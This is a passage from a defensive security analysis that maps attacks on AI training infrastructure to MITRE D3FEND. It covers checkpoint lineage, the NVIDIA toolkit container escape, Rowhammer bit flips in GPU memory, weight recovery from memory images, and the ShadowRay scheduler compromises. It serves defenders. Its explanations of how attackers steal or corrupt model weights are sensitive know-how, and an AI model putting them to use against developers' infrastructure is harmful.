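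D3FEND's File class also does not distinguish files by size, so the ontology can't express that a slow connection protects a 2 TB file from theft but not a 2 KB one.

Lineage, the chain from each checkpoint to the next, is the hardest to add. Training resumes from the last checkpoint, so tampering in one can pass into every later one and into any model that a team derives from them. If the developer finds the damage a month later, restoring the altered file does not repair the checkpoints that came from it. The developer needs to know which ones those are, and may have to repeat the training since then. Version 1.4.0 of the ontology added a `derived-from` relation as part of its work on clocks and timers, which an engineer could use to diagram this chain. But D3FEND's inference does not use the history of particular files, so looking up an attack on one checkpoint would still return no warning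 about the next.

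## GPU nodes

Encryption in the checkpoint store protects weights only until a job loads them. A GPU needs decrypted weights to compute, so every node that runs a model holds an unencrypted copy of part of it until the job ends. An attacker who gains access to the node can copy that part, change it, or use the job's credentials to fetch the rest from the store.

### What a node contains and where the weights are

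A node for large models is typically a Linux server with eight GPUs. The GPU driver consists of modules that run inside the Linux kernel, with access to the whole machine, and libraries that programs call. Most jobs run in containers, which package a program with its files but share the host's kernel with everything else on the node. Containers can't use the GPUs by default, so NVIDIA's Container Toolkit adds the device files and driver libraries as each container starts.

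Each GPU has its own memory and its own firmware, the built-in software that starts the card and manages its hardware. Data-centre GPUs mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor, while workstation cards use a cheaper type called GDDR. Fast links such as NVIDIA's NVLink connect the GPUs inside a node, and network cards connect nodes to each other.

When a job starts, the node usually reads the weight shards from the store into main memory, decrypts them there and copies them over the PCI Express bus into GPU memory, where they stay until the job ends. During training, pieces of the model also cross the links between GPUs, and each new checkpoint passes back through main memory or a local disk. Weights can therefore be in several places on a node at once, and deleting the local files doesn't remove the copies in memory.

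One node rarely holds a whole large model. A node with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB of GPU memory, so a trillion-parameter model with 2 TB of weights needs at least four such nodes. An attacker who reads the GPU memory of one node gets less than a third of the weights. But if that node's job has a token that can read the full checkpoint, an attacker who steals the token can copy all of them.

MITRE's August 2026 list of artifact classes covers these layers unevenly:

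| Layer | Closest D3FEND class | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Host's Linux kernel | Kernel | Exact |
| GPU driver | Display Device Driver | Broad |
| Container Toolkit | Container Runtime | Broad |
| Container image | Container Image | Exact |
| GPU | Graphics Processing Unit | Exact |
| GPU firmware | Graphics Card Firmware | Exact |
| GPU memory | RAM | Broad |
| Link between GPUs | Physical Link | Broad |

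The list has no class for GPU memory, which holds the weights most of the time. An engineer can use the RAM class instead, but it doesn't distinguish GPU memory from host memory, even though different hardware controls access to each.

D3FEND's exact match for GPU firmware does not help much either. MITRE's *Graphics Card Firmware*, in a copy from September 2026, defines the class as firmware installed on a computer's graphics card and lists no related offensive techniques. MITRE's *Container Runtime* also lists none. It defines a runtime as a layer between a container's process and the kernel that often handles system calls. That definition fits the Container Toolkit only loosely, because the Toolkit does its main work before the job's process starts.

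### Escaping a container through NVIDIA's toolkit

In July 2025 the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, that lets a malicious container take over its host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* traces the flaw to the toolkit's handling of hooks, small helper programs that run while a container is being set up. One hook ran on the host with high privileges but accepted environment settings from the container's image. An attacker could use such a setting to make the hook load a library from the image and run its code as root, the account with full control of a Linux machine.

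The attack takes little skill, requiring only a malicious library and three lines in the file that builds the container image, according to SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw*. The article lists proprietary AI models among the data at risk where customers share machines. The Hacker News (2025) gives the severity score as 9.0 out of 10. An AI developer that never rents out its nodes is still exposed if it runs images from contractors or public repositories.

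ATT&CK classifies the result as Escape to Host (T1611), and D3FEND lists no defences against it. MITRE's *Escape to Host* page, on version 0.26.1 of the D3FEND site, shows only a notice that the technique has no artifacts yet. The ATLAS entry of the same name, AML.T0105, also covers an attacker changing an AI agent's configuration so that its tools run on the host instead of in the sandbox. D3FEND has no artifacts for that entry either.

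As with checkpoint theft, an engineer can split the attack into steps and look up each one:

| Step | ATT&CK technique | D3FEND's result |
|---|---|---|
| Start the hostile image | Deploy Container (T1610) | None |
| Make the hook load the library | Dynamic Linker Hijacking (T1574.006) | Parent technique links to Execution Isolation |
| Gain root rights | Exploitation for Privilege Escalation (T1068) | Inferred relationships |
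| Leave the container | Escape to Host (T1611) | None |

Splitting the attack into steps helps less here, because only the middle two steps have mappings. MITRE lists no artifacts for *Deploy Container* or for *Container Administration Command*, which covers attackers who run commands through Docker or Kubernetes. *Exploitation for Privilege Escalation* has a graph of inferred relationships, but its definition covers any software flaw that gives an attacker more rights, so it isn't specific to containers.

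The other result comes from MITRE's *Execution Isolation*, a group of techniques that keep processes away from memory, devices and files they don't need. Its related attacks include Hijack Execution Flow, the parent of Dynamic Linker Hijacking, but neither Escape to Host nor T1068. The omission is odd because the purpose of a container is to isolate processes. The reference for one technique in the group, *Kernel-based Process Isolation*, is an overview of seccomp, a Linux feature that limits the system calls a process can make. Seccomp blocks many escapes that start with an unusual system call, but it would have done little here because the vulnerable hook ran outside the container's restrictions.

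An engineer can choose better defences from the catalogue by hand:

| Technique | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software Update (D3-SU) | Useful | Replaces the vulnerable hook |
| Software Inventory (D3-SWI) | Useful | Finds nodes that still have the old toolkit |
| Application Configuration Hardening (D3-ACH) | Useful | Turns off the hook on nodes that can't be upgraded yet |
| Container Image Analysis (D3-CIA) | Useful | Can reject an image that changes how libraries load |
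| Hardware-based Process Isolation (D3-HBPI) | Useful | A virtual machine around each customer's containers contains the escape |
| Kernel-based Process Isolation (D3-KBPI) | Generic | Stops other escapes, but not this one |

Both the toolkit and the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters, need the update. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025) lists toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 and GPU Operator versions up to 25.3.0 as affected, and gives 1.17.8 and 25.3.1 as the fixed versions. A developer that checks only manually installed copies of the toolkit may miss those that the operator installed.

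Other public mappings fill part of the gap. An old edition of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1611 Escape to Host Mappings* matches the technique to controls from NIST, the US standards agency, including process isolation and flaw remediation. Since October 2022, MITRE has linked D3FEND's techniques to NIST's catalogue, so an engineer can go from the attack to a NIST control and from there to D3FEND without using an artifact.

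MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for Escape to Host* (2025) recommends looking for unexpected privileged containers, unusual mounts of the host's files, and later processes on the host outside normal container isolation. The NVIDIA flaw needs neither a privileged container nor an unusual mount, so only the last sign is likely to appear, and by then the attacker already has root privileges.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

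Rowhammer attacks can sometimes let a program change data that it has no permission to write. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges in rows of cells, and reading one row many times in quick succession can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows. Researchers have used Rowhammer against ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

*GPUHammer* (2025) describes the first Rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA GPU with its own memory, an A6000 with GDDR6. The A6000 is a popular workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. GPU memory refreshes at least every 32 milliseconds, more often than ordinary memory, so an attacker has less time to cause an error. It may also have undocumented defences inside the chip. The attack used the GPU's many parallel threads to read rows fast enough, and used access times to find which addresses were physically close.

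The researchers then used the errors to corrupt another program's model on the same GPU. Flipping one bit cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80 per cent to below 1 per cent. The drop was so large because a 16-bit weight has five exponent bits, and switching the top one from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. The error then spreads through every later layer and overwhelms the correct values.

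According to *GPUThor* (2026), three later projects showed that GPU Rowhammer can do more than damage a model and can lead to control of the whole system. On CPUs, attackers commonly gain this control by flipping a bit in a page table, which records which memory belongs to each program. GPUs keep page tables in their own memory, and a corrupted entry can give a program access to memory it should never reach.

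NVIDIA recommends error-correcting code (ECC) as the main defence against bit-flip attacks. ECC stores extra bits with the data and can typically repair one wrong bit in a small block and detect two. This makes attacks hard when flips are rare, but *GPUThor* reports up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier GPU attacks. With that many, more flips fall in the same block, beyond what the code can repair, and the paper concludes that ECC isn't a secure defence.

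These results come from GDDR memory, but large training clusters mostly use HBM. GPUHammer also tested an A100, a data-centre GPU with HBM, and found no bit flips. This is only weak evidence that the A100 is safe, because the A6000 was also thought safe until someone found an effective way to attack it. Still, a developer should worry first about workstation cards that it shares between users, such as those used for small experiments.

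ATT&CK has no technique for Rowhammer. Runtime Data Manipulation (T1565.003) fits the damage to a model. Exploitation for Privilege Escalation (T1068) fits the takeover of the host, though its definition concerns programming errors and Rowhammer exploits a physical weakness. MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses, CWE, is more helpful because CWE-1256, on software that can misuse hardware features, uses Rowhammer as a worked example. An engineer still has to choose a D3FEND class for the memory under attack, and RAM is the closest.

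D3FEND has no entry for ECC. The closest is Radiation Hardening (D3-RH), which MITRE added in March 2026, in the same version that expanded its coverage of spacecraft. Satellite designers use the same mechanism to correct bits flipped by cosmic rays, but a developer who wants protection from another user's program is unlikely to look under that entry.

Hashing the checkpoint file doesn't detect a bit flip in GPU memory, because the file on disk hasn't changed. During inference, the weights in GPU memory normally stay the same, so a small program on the GPU could compute a checksum of them at regular intervals. An H100 can read its 80 GB in under 30 milliseconds, so a checksum every few minutes would take almost no GPU time. This doesn't work during training, when every step changes the weights. D3FEND has File Integrity Monitoring for files but no technique for data in GPU memory.

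The simplest defence is not to let users who don't trust each other share a GPU. The attacker has to run code on the same card as the victim, so giving each user a whole card stops them from damaging somebody else's model this way. It doesn't stop them from attacking the host through their own card.

### Whether host defences carry over

MITRE's *Hardware-based Process Isolation* is the clearest example of a technique that partly carries over to GPUs. It describes a memory management unit (MMU), which gives each process its own address space, and an IOMMU, which limits the parts of main memory that an attached device can reach. GPUs have their own MMU, so the idea applies. According to the article, a device on a PCI Express port can read and write main memory directly if nothing limits it. GPUs are such devices, so enabling the IOMMU is a useful control on any GPU node.

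Rowhammer bypasses address checks because the attacker reads only memory it is allowed to read, and those reads cause errors in adjacent memory. An IOMMU can block a hijacked GPU from most of the host's memory, but the GPU still needs access to the driver's buffers, which an attacker may be able to corrupt.

The technique's definition also covers only preventing one process from *writing* to another's memory, but some GPU flaws let a process read it. The news site OODA Loop reported one that affected Apple, Qualcomm and AMD chips and could expose large amounts of data from GPU memory. Trail of Bits, the company that found the flaw in 2023 and disclosed it in January 2024, reconstructed another user's conversation with a language model just by reading data that the GPU hadn't cleared.

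Techniques that watch or stop processes work on the part of the job that runs on the host:

- System Call Analysis (D3-SCA) can see a program open the GPU. After that, the program usually hands over work by writing to shared memory, with no system call for each task.
- Process Code Segment Verification (D3-PCSV) checks only code on the host. The GPU's code is in GPU memory, so the check misses it.
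- Process Suspension (D3-PS) pauses the host program, but work that it has already sent to the GPU can continue.
- Process Termination (D3-PT) carries over best, because the driver normally stops a program's GPU work and frees its memory when the program ends.

Memory protections carry over badly to GPUs. Ordinary systems place parts of a program at unpredictable addresses, which D3FEND calls Segment Address Offset Randomization (D3-SAOR), and refuse to execute data as code, which it calls Process Segment Execution Prevention (D3-PSEP). In *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*, Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024) found that GPU systems lack essential protections of this kind. They overflowed buffers in GPU programs and ran code of their choosing on the GPU. A developer can't assume that an equivalent host setting protects code on the GPU.

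Firmware checks need the least adaptation. MITRE's *Firmware Verification* compares a cryptographic hash of the firmware with a stored one, and *Peripheral Firmware Verification* does the same for attached devices. MITRE warns that each device needs its own trusted baseline. A cluster with three GPU models and two firmware versions of each needs six baselines, and an upgrade in progress can look like tampering.

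MITRE's *Unverified Peripheral Firmware Loaded*, from its catalogue of threats to embedded devices, distinguishes firmware stored in a chip on the device, which someone with physical access can alter, from firmware stored in a file on the host, which anyone who can run code there may be able to replace. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have both kinds, and the driver loads the file when it starts. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signatures, so a changed file should fail to load. A signature check may not detect an old, validly signed version with a known flaw, but a hash comparison does.

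The boundary between host and GPU also limits forensic investigators. *The impact of GPU-assisted malware on memory forensics* (Balzarotti, Di Pietro and Villani, 2015) examines when an image of the host's memory is enough to find malware that uses an Intel GPU. It was sometimes enough, but malware could hide part of its activity by moving work to the GPU. The GPUs studied used the host's main memory, so a host image should contain even less evidence on a data-centre node, where GPU memory is separate.

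A host memory image is still valuable because its Python objects describe the model's layers and show where each block of weights is in GPU memory. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik et al., 2024) presents a tool that uses these objects to find the weights in an image of GPU memory and recover the running model. The tool recovered all 30 test models with complete accuracy. An investigator who suspects that somebody has altered a deployed model therefore needs both images. An attacker with root access to the node could use the same method to steal the weights without touching the checkpoint store.

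### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing is meant to protect a job from the host, including its administrators. On NVIDIA's H100, the job runs in a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts. The GPU blocks the host from reading GPU memory, and the driver encrypts everything that passes between the virtual machine and the GPU. If the hardware works as designed, an attacker with root access to the host can read only the job's encrypted data.

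The model's owner needs proof that the protection is on before sending the weights. This is called attestation, and works roughly as follows:

1. NVIDIA puts a unique private key in each GPU during manufacturing and issues a certificate for it.
2. The owner's verifier sends a random number to the GPU, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
3. The GPU returns a report, signed with its key, that includes the number and measurements of its firmware and settings.
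4. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate and the measurements, and does the same for the virtual machine.
5. If everything matches, a key service releases the key that decrypts the checkpoint.

D3FEND has an Enclave class for a protected area of this kind, but the August 2026 catalogue has no technique named for attestation or for encrypting memory. An engineer would have to put the control together from parts:

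| Part of the control | Closest D3FEND technique | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the host from GPU memory | Hardware-based Process Isolation (D3-HBPI) | Protection from the host's administrator |
| Encrypting data on its way to the GPU | Message Encryption (D3-MENCR) | The bus inside the server |
| Measuring the firmware | TPM Boot Integrity (D3-TBI) and Peripheral Firmware Verification (D3-PFV) | Measurements that the GPU signs itself |
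| Releasing the key after a good report | Access Mediation (D3-AMED) | A decision that depends on the state of the machine |

TPM Boot Integrity is the D3FEND technique closest to attestation. A TPM is a security chip on the host that records what software the machine started, and a remote party can check its signed record. But the record covers only the host's start-up, so it can't be used to verify the GPU.

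Dividing the control into D3FEND techniques also omits the order of events. The control works because the key service checks the report before it sends the key. A design that sent the key first and checked the report afterwards would use the same techniques but protect nothing.

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu et al., 2024) reports that confidential computing slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7 per cent, and larger models almost not at all, because the overhead comes mainly from encrypting data on its way to and from the GPU. Training across many GPUs is harder to protect because the H100 generation doesn't encrypt NVLink traffic. NVIDIA added NVLink encryption in the next generation, Blackwell.

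Physical access is a more serious limit. The 2025 TEE.fail attack used a cheap device, placed between a server's processor and its memory, to extract the keys that Intel's processors use to sign reports. With those keys, an attacker could forge the processor's part of the evidence and undermine NVIDIA's GPU protection as well. The H100 also doesn't encrypt its HBM, and relies on the difficulty of reading memory inside the GPU package. A developer that rents GPUs therefore still has to trust whoever can open the servers.

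Attestation also does not show what a job does with the weights. A correctly measured virtual machine can run a program that copies them to the internet, and the GPU's report would still show no problem. The developer has to review the code it allows to run and limit outbound traffic.

### Scorecard

| Attack on the node | Artifact class used | Defences returned | Useful | What D3FEND can't express | Version or date |
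|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container escape (T1611, AML.T0105) | None | 0 | 0 | A privileged helper that accepts settings from an untrusted image | Site 0.26.1, September 2026, for T1611; August 2026 for AML.T0105 |
| Bit flips in GPU memory | None, as ATT&CK has no technique for it | 0 | 0 | Errors in neighbouring memory rows, and ECC against them | Catalogue of August 2026 |
| Tampering with GPU firmware | Graphics Card Firmware | 0, as the class has no related attacks | 0 | An old but validly signed version | Class page of September 2026 |

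MITRE could fix the first and last rows by adding restrictions to existing classes, but the middle row also needs a class for GPU memory. Even with new classes, D3FEND would not show whether two jobs share a GPU, which determines whether one user can damage another's model by flipping bits. Its inference compares types of object, and a GPU's type is the same however many users it has.

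## Job schedulers and cluster orchestrators

A GPU node runs whatever code the scheduler sends it, so an attacker who can submit a job can run code on the node without exploiting a flaw in the driver or the container toolkit. The hostile job also looks much like a legitimate one when it runs.

### What the right to submit a job includes

To submit a job, an engineer specifies a command, the number of nodes and GPUs it needs, an account to run it under, and usually a container image. The scheduler queues the job, orders the queue by priority and each team's quota, and starts the command on all the job's nodes once enough are free. A single submission for 128 nodes with eight GPUs each usually starts 1,024 processes, one per GPU. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that job costs about $49,000 a day.

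Slurm, the usual scheduler on supercomputers, has a central controller and an agent on every node. The agent starts processes under the engineer's Linux account. Kubernetes starts containers and gives each one a service account. Ray divides a Python program into tasks and spreads them over a cluster. One machine, the head node, accepts jobs and directs the others. Developers often run Ray on top of Kubernetes.

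Jobs also need secrets, such as a token for the checkpoint store or a password for a database. Engineers usually supply them as environment variables or files, which any code in the job can read. On Kubernetes, anyone who can create containers in a namespace (a section of the cluster, often one per team) can attach any secret in that namespace to a new container, even without permission to read secrets directly. An administrator who reviews only the list of people allowed to read secrets will therefore miss those who can get them by submitting jobs.

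Slurm clusters commonly have a different weak point, one secret key shared by every node. The nodes use it to check each other's identity through a tool called MUNGE. An attacker who becomes root on one node, for instance by escaping from a container, can read the key and submit jobs as any user.

### ShadowRay

Ray's job interface accepts web requests that contain shell commands. A command normally runs on the head node and can start tasks on every other node. Until late 2025, open-source Ray had no built-in way to verify who sent a request. By default the interface accepts connections only from its own machine, but many container setups open it to the network, and a loose firewall rule then exposes it to the internet.

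The security company Bishop Fox reported the missing check in 2023. It became CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, fixed four other flaws reported at about the same time but disputed this one. It argued that Ray exists to run code that its users send, and that the documentation tells them to keep clusters inside a controlled network.

In March 2024 another security company, Oligo, published *ShadowRay*, its report on attackers who had been using the interface for at least seven months. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters. Some held passwords for production databases, private SSH keys, cloud credentials, and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face and Stripe. On others, attackers had installed cryptocurrency miners or reverse shells, programs that connect out to the attacker and wait for commands. Oligo valued the machines and computing power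 the attackers could reach at almost $1 billion, a figure that does not measure the victims' losses.

MITRE's ATLAS case study of the same name, AML.CS0023, follows Oligo's account. It also covers the theft of models and data, although the evidence is stronger for stolen credentials and cryptocurrency mining than for stolen weights.

Anyscale's argument has some force, because a scheduler that runs arbitrary commands is working as designed, as a remote login service is. But login services require a credential, and a network boundary can't separate the users inside it. An attacker who has taken over a researcher's laptop or a neighbouring container is already past the firewall. The dispute also made the problem harder to detect, because many vulnerability scanners leave out disputed entries, so a developer could scan a cluster, see a clean report and still have the open interface.

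In *ShadowRay 2.0* (November 2025), Oligo described renewed, larger-scale attacks by a group that used hijacked Ray clusters to find and attack others. The attackers submitted jobs that used Ray's own scheduling functions to reach every node. They limited their miners to about 60 per cent of the processors to avoid notice, killed rival miners, and scheduled a task to fetch new instructions every 15 minutes. One cluster held 240 GB of source code, models and data. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand during the first campaign, though not all of them were necessarily compromised.

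Ray 2.52, also from late 2025, added token authentication. Administrators have to switch it on, so upgrading alone didn't close the interface.

### What D3FEND returns for the attack

Four ATT&CK techniques cover most of what the attackers did, although some fit loosely:

| Step | ATT&CK technique | Fit with ShadowRay | Defences in D3FEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit a hostile job | Container Orchestration Job (T1053.007) | Loose, as it concerns timed jobs | 16 |
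| Run it in a new container | Deploy Container (T1610) | Only where the attacker moves on to Kubernetes | 0 |
| Collect credentials | Container API (T1552.007) | Partial, as many secrets were in the job's own environment | 9 |
| Mine cryptocurrency | Compute Hijacking (T1496.001) | Close | 0 for the parent technique |

ATT&CK has no technique for submitting an ordinary batch job to a scheduler that accepts it. The nearest technique, T1053.007, covers timed jobs. MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* gives the example of a Kubernetes CronJob, which starts containers at set times, and lists ordinary user permissions as enough to abuse it.

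The 16 defences come from a January 2025 copy of MITRE's entry for the *Container Orchestration Job* attack, when the ontology was at version 1.0.0. The attack `modifies` a Job Schedule, `executes` a Scheduled Job and `invokes` Create Process, the system call that starts a program. The ratings below are for a hostile job on a training cluster.

| Defences | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled Job Analysis | Useful | Can find a timed job that nobody approved, if the tool reads the orchestrator's records |
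| Executable Allowlisting | Useful | Blocks a downloaded miner, but not a Python script |
| Process Spawn Analysis, Process Lineage Analysis | Useful | Can flag a miner that a training process started |
| Hardware-based, Kernel-based and Application-based Process Isolation, System Call Filtering | Generic | Limit what the job reaches on the node, but still let it run |
| Executable Denylisting, System Call Analysis | Generic | Catch known tools or unusual calls |
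| Process Termination, Process Suspension | Generic | Stop one copy of the program |
| Host Shutdown, Host Reboot | Irrelevant | The orchestrator can start the job on another node |
| System Daemon Monitoring, Process Self-Modification Detection | Irrelevant | The job needn't alter a system service or its own code |

Of the 16 D3FEND techniques, only Scheduled Job Analysis examines the schedule itself. The other 15 act on a running job or on the call that starts a process, and none covers who may submit a job, under which account or on how many machines. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's mapping fills part of that gap by listing separation of duties and least privilege against the same attack technique. It also lists Microsoft's alerts for Windows machines, which will do little for a Linux cluster.

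MITRE maps no D3FEND artifacts to T1610, as described under container escapes. The technique's ATT&CK page, *Deploy Container*, recommends blocking direct remote access to internal systems, limiting the container dashboard to people who need it, and granting Kubernetes permissions by namespace instead of for the whole cluster. The first of these would have stopped outsiders from reaching Ray's interface. The page's detection advice is harder to use at an AI developer. It recommends flagging containers that a non-administrator starts remotely from an image that is outside an approved list or tagged "latest", the label for the newest version. Researchers start new images all day, so the approved list must keep pace with them.

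Credentials give the best result. MITRE's *Container API*, in a copy from November 2025, connects the attack to the class Credential through `accesses`, and from there to nine defences. Five suit the secrets that jobs carry:

- Credential Compromise Scope Analysis works out which secrets the attacker could have read.
- Credential Revocation cancels them.
- Reissue Credential gives the legitimate jobs working replacements.
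- Credential Rotation changes secrets regularly, so that a stolen one soon expires.
- Decoy User Credential plants a false secret, which works as a decoy checkpoint does.

Authentication Cache Invalidation, Credential Transmission Scoping and Credential Hardening apply here as they would to any system. Multi-factor Authentication is irrelevant because a training job can't approve a login prompt. None of the nine techniques would lead an engineer to give a job fewer secrets, which is the simplest defence, since a hostile job can't read a token that the cluster doesn't hold.

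D3FEND has no countermeasures for mining at the level of the parent technique, where MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (site version 0.26.1) lists no artifacts. ATT&CK's *Resource Hijacking* (MITRE, 2019) explains that preventive controls can't easily stop an attack that abuses a system's normal features. Quotas still limit the damage on a shared cluster. If a team may use at most 64 GPUs, an attacker using one of its accounts can't take 1,024.

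Compute hijacking is hard to detect on a training cluster because the victim's normal work looks like the attack. MITRE's *Multi-Platform Behavioral Detection for Compute Hijacking* (2025) looks for long-running, resource-hungry programs, often with lasting outside connections and disguised names. That is a good signal on an office laptop, but a training cluster normally runs at full load for weeks. A better check is to compare compute use with the scheduler's records and verify that a known person submitted each job for a known project. GPU activity with no matching job is suspicious. However, the ShadowRay attackers came in through the scheduler, so their work could have a job record like any other, and only the missing owner would reveal it.

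### Classes built for Kubernetes and for timed tasks

D3FEND is better supplied with classes for schedulers than for GPU hardware. MITRE's August 2026 list includes Container Orchestration Software, Orchestration Controller, Orchestration Server, Orchestration Worker, Job Scheduler Software, Job Schedule and Scheduled Job. Going by the names, they fit the three systems unequally:

| Object | Closest D3FEND class | Kubernetes | Slurm | Ray |
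|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scheduling software | Container Orchestration Software or Job Scheduler Software | Exact | Exact | Broad |
| Central controller | Orchestration Controller | Exact | Broad | Broad |
| Machine that runs the work | Orchestration Worker | Exact | Broad | Broad |
| Job waiting for free nodes | Scheduled Job | Broad | Broad | Broad |
| Account that the job runs under | Service Account or a user account class | Exact | Exact | Broad |
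| Secret passed to the job | Credential | Broad | Broad | Broad |
| Rule on who may submit | Access Control Configuration | Broad | Broad | Broad |
| Queue, with its priorities and quotas | None | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The orchestration classes fit Kubernetes. Ray moves Python functions between machines, with or without containers, so neither software class describes it well. Its accounts are a broad match because Ray normally runs every job on a cluster under the same operating-system account. A defence that compares the behaviour of different accounts therefore attributes hostile and legitimate Ray jobs to the same user.

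Slurm fits D3FEND's Job Scheduler Software artifact well, but its jobs are harder to map. A scheduled task on an ordinary computer, such as a nightly backup, is one program that one machine starts at a set time. A training job starts when its nodes are free, and it may consist of a thousand processes under one job number. ATT&CK technique T1053.007 (Container Orchestration Job) also concerns clusters, but the defences that D3FEND infers for it mostly act on a program on one host.

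D3FEND's Evict techniques can mislead responders on an orchestrated cluster. MITRE's definition of the Container Orchestration Job attack notes that a deployment can keep a set number of containers running. If a responder kills one, the orchestrator starts another, so Process Termination achieves nothing by itself. Host Reboot is worse, because the hostile job can move to another node while the reboot interrupts any legitimate training run using that machine, and large training runs often stop when they lose one node. The responder should first delete the job at the controller, then block the account that submitted it, and only then clean the nodes. Suspending a process instead of killing it lets an investigator examine the container's memory, and the orchestrator may not replace the container if it still counts as running.

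The name Scheduled Job Analysis can mislead in the same way. A tool that reads each server's crontab would have found the tasks that the 2025 attackers left there. It would miss a Kubernetes CronJob, which is stored in the cluster's database and starts an ordinary container on schedule. D3FEND uses the same name for analyzing both kinds of schedule, so a developer has to ask the vendor which ones the product reads.

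### Starting from the weakness

In 2023, MITRE made it possible to start from a weakness on the D3FEND site, first by showing which artifacts the weakness affects and then, in October, by inferring countermeasures. An engineer with an open Ray interface would start at CWE-306, Missing Authentication for Critical Function. MITRE's *CWE-306* is a base-level entry, specific enough to assign to a real product. The definition in GCVE's *CWE 306* covers functions that need a provable identity or consume a significant amount of resources. Ray's job interface meets both parts of that definition, regardless of Anyscale's position.

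The query changes only at its first step. In place of the attack's restriction, it looks for the artifact in which the weakness can occur:

```
d3f:CWE-306 rdfs:subClassOf [ owl:onProperty d3f:weakness-of ;
                              owl:someValuesFrom ?target ] .
```

After that it climbs the hierarchy and collects defences as before.

The natural target for CWE-306 is Authentication Function, which MITRE's *Authentication Function* defines as code that authenticates a user account by verifying a credential. The class has three related weaknesses, and running the query would settle whether CWE-306 is one of them. If it is, the two routes give the engineer very different lists:

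| Tactic | From the attack (T1053.007) | From the class Authentication Function |
|---|---|---|
| Model | None | Some |
| Harden | None | Some |
| Detect | 6 | None |
| Isolate | 6 | Some |
| Deceive | None | None |
| Evict | 4 | None |
| Restore | None | Some |

The attack route returns ways to detect, contain and remove a hostile job after it is submitted. The weakness route returns ways to understand, strengthen and repair the software, which are more useful to the team that runs the cluster than to the team that responds to incidents. The lists share only the Isolate tactic, so an engineer who follows one route misses the other's defences outside that tactic. MITRE lists no attacks against Authentication Function, so that class does not link the weakness to T1053.007 in either direction.

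The weakness route also has a logical problem. The restriction would make CWE-306 a weakness of some authentication function, but Ray's interface had no such function. Defences that strengthen an authentication function only work if one exists. D3FEND's restrictions tie a flaw to an object and can't directly express that a required object is missing. A reader will usually understand what to do, but software that matches a cluster inventory against the ontology would find no authentication function in Ray and might conclude that the weakness doesn't apply.

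An engineer who knows the problem can pick better controls from the August 2026 catalogue by hand:

| Technique | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inbound Traffic Filtering (D3-ITF) | Useful | Keeps the internet away from the job interface |
| Proxy-based Web Server Access Mediation (D3-PBWSAM) | Useful | Makes users log in before a request reaches Ray |
| Agent Authentication (D3-AA) | Useful | Covers checks on the people and programs that submit jobs, such as Ray's tokens |
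| Access Policy Administration (D3-APA) | Useful | Sets who may submit to which queue, and under which account |
| Outbound Traffic Filtering (D3-OTF) | Useful | Stops a miner from reaching its pool and a job from sending secrets out |
| Asset Vulnerability Enumeration (D3-AVE) | Generic | Misses the flaw if the scanner skips disputed entries |

The first two would have blocked the ShadowRay attackers at the start. The third matters most against someone already inside the network. Outbound filtering takes more work than it appears, because training jobs legitimately download packages and code from the same public sites that the 2025 attackers used to deliver their programs. A developer can copy approved packages to an internal server and then block the cluster's outbound connections.

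### Poisoned images and build pipelines

An attacker without the right to submit jobs can change what an authorised engineer's job runs. In Implant Internal Image (T1525), the attacker puts malicious code into a container image in the victim's registry, the server that stores images. MITRE's *Implant Internal Image* notes that the access can last if the software that builds new machines always takes the latest image. Every later job then starts the attacker's code with valid credentials and under a real engineer's name. D3FEND has inferred relationships for T1525 but none for the closest ATLAS entry, MITRE's *Container Registry*, in which the attacker overwrites an existing image name or tag, and the image may include a manipulated model.

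Naming images by hash instead of by tag is the practical defence, because anyone with write access can move a tag to another image but can't do the same with a hash. Container Image Analysis (D3-CIA) can then inspect an image once, before approval, and the cluster can reject any image that hasn't passed.

Build pipelines automatically test code and produce the container images that the cluster runs. MITRE's *Poisoned Pipeline Execution* (2025) describes attackers who plant commands in material that the pipeline trusts. If the developer runs the pipeline on its own machines, the commands run inside its network. AI developers often have a reason to do this, since tests of training code need GPUs. A code change from an outside contributor can then start a program on a GPU node without anyone approving a job. Tests of outside code belong on separate nodes that hold no credentials and that the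 developer wipes after each run.

### Scorecard

| Attack or weakness | Artifact class used | Defences returned | Useful | What D3FEND can't express | Version or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile job (T1053.007) | Job Schedule, Scheduled Job, Create Process | 16 | 4 | One job that runs as many processes on many machines | January 2025 |
| New container (T1610) | None | 0 | 0 | Which images and privileges a submitter may use | Site 0.26.1, September 2026 |
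| Container credentials (T1552.007) | Credential | 9 | 5 | That the right to submit a job can include the right to read secrets | November 2025 |
| Theft of computing (T1496, the parent of T1496.001) | None | 0 | 0 | Heavy use with no authorised project behind it | Site 0.26.1, September 2026 |
| Missing authentication (CWE-306) | Authentication Function, if the query confirms the link | Some, under four tactics | Not rated | A check that the software lacks | December 2025 or later |

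## Inference endpoints

A developer can close its checkpoint store and scheduler to outsiders, but a commercial inference endpoint has to accept text that customers choose and return the model's answers. An attacker can exploit a bug in the software that handles requests, or send requests that the software handles correctly and exploit the model's responses. D3FEND covers the first kind of attack much better than the second.

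### What happens to a request

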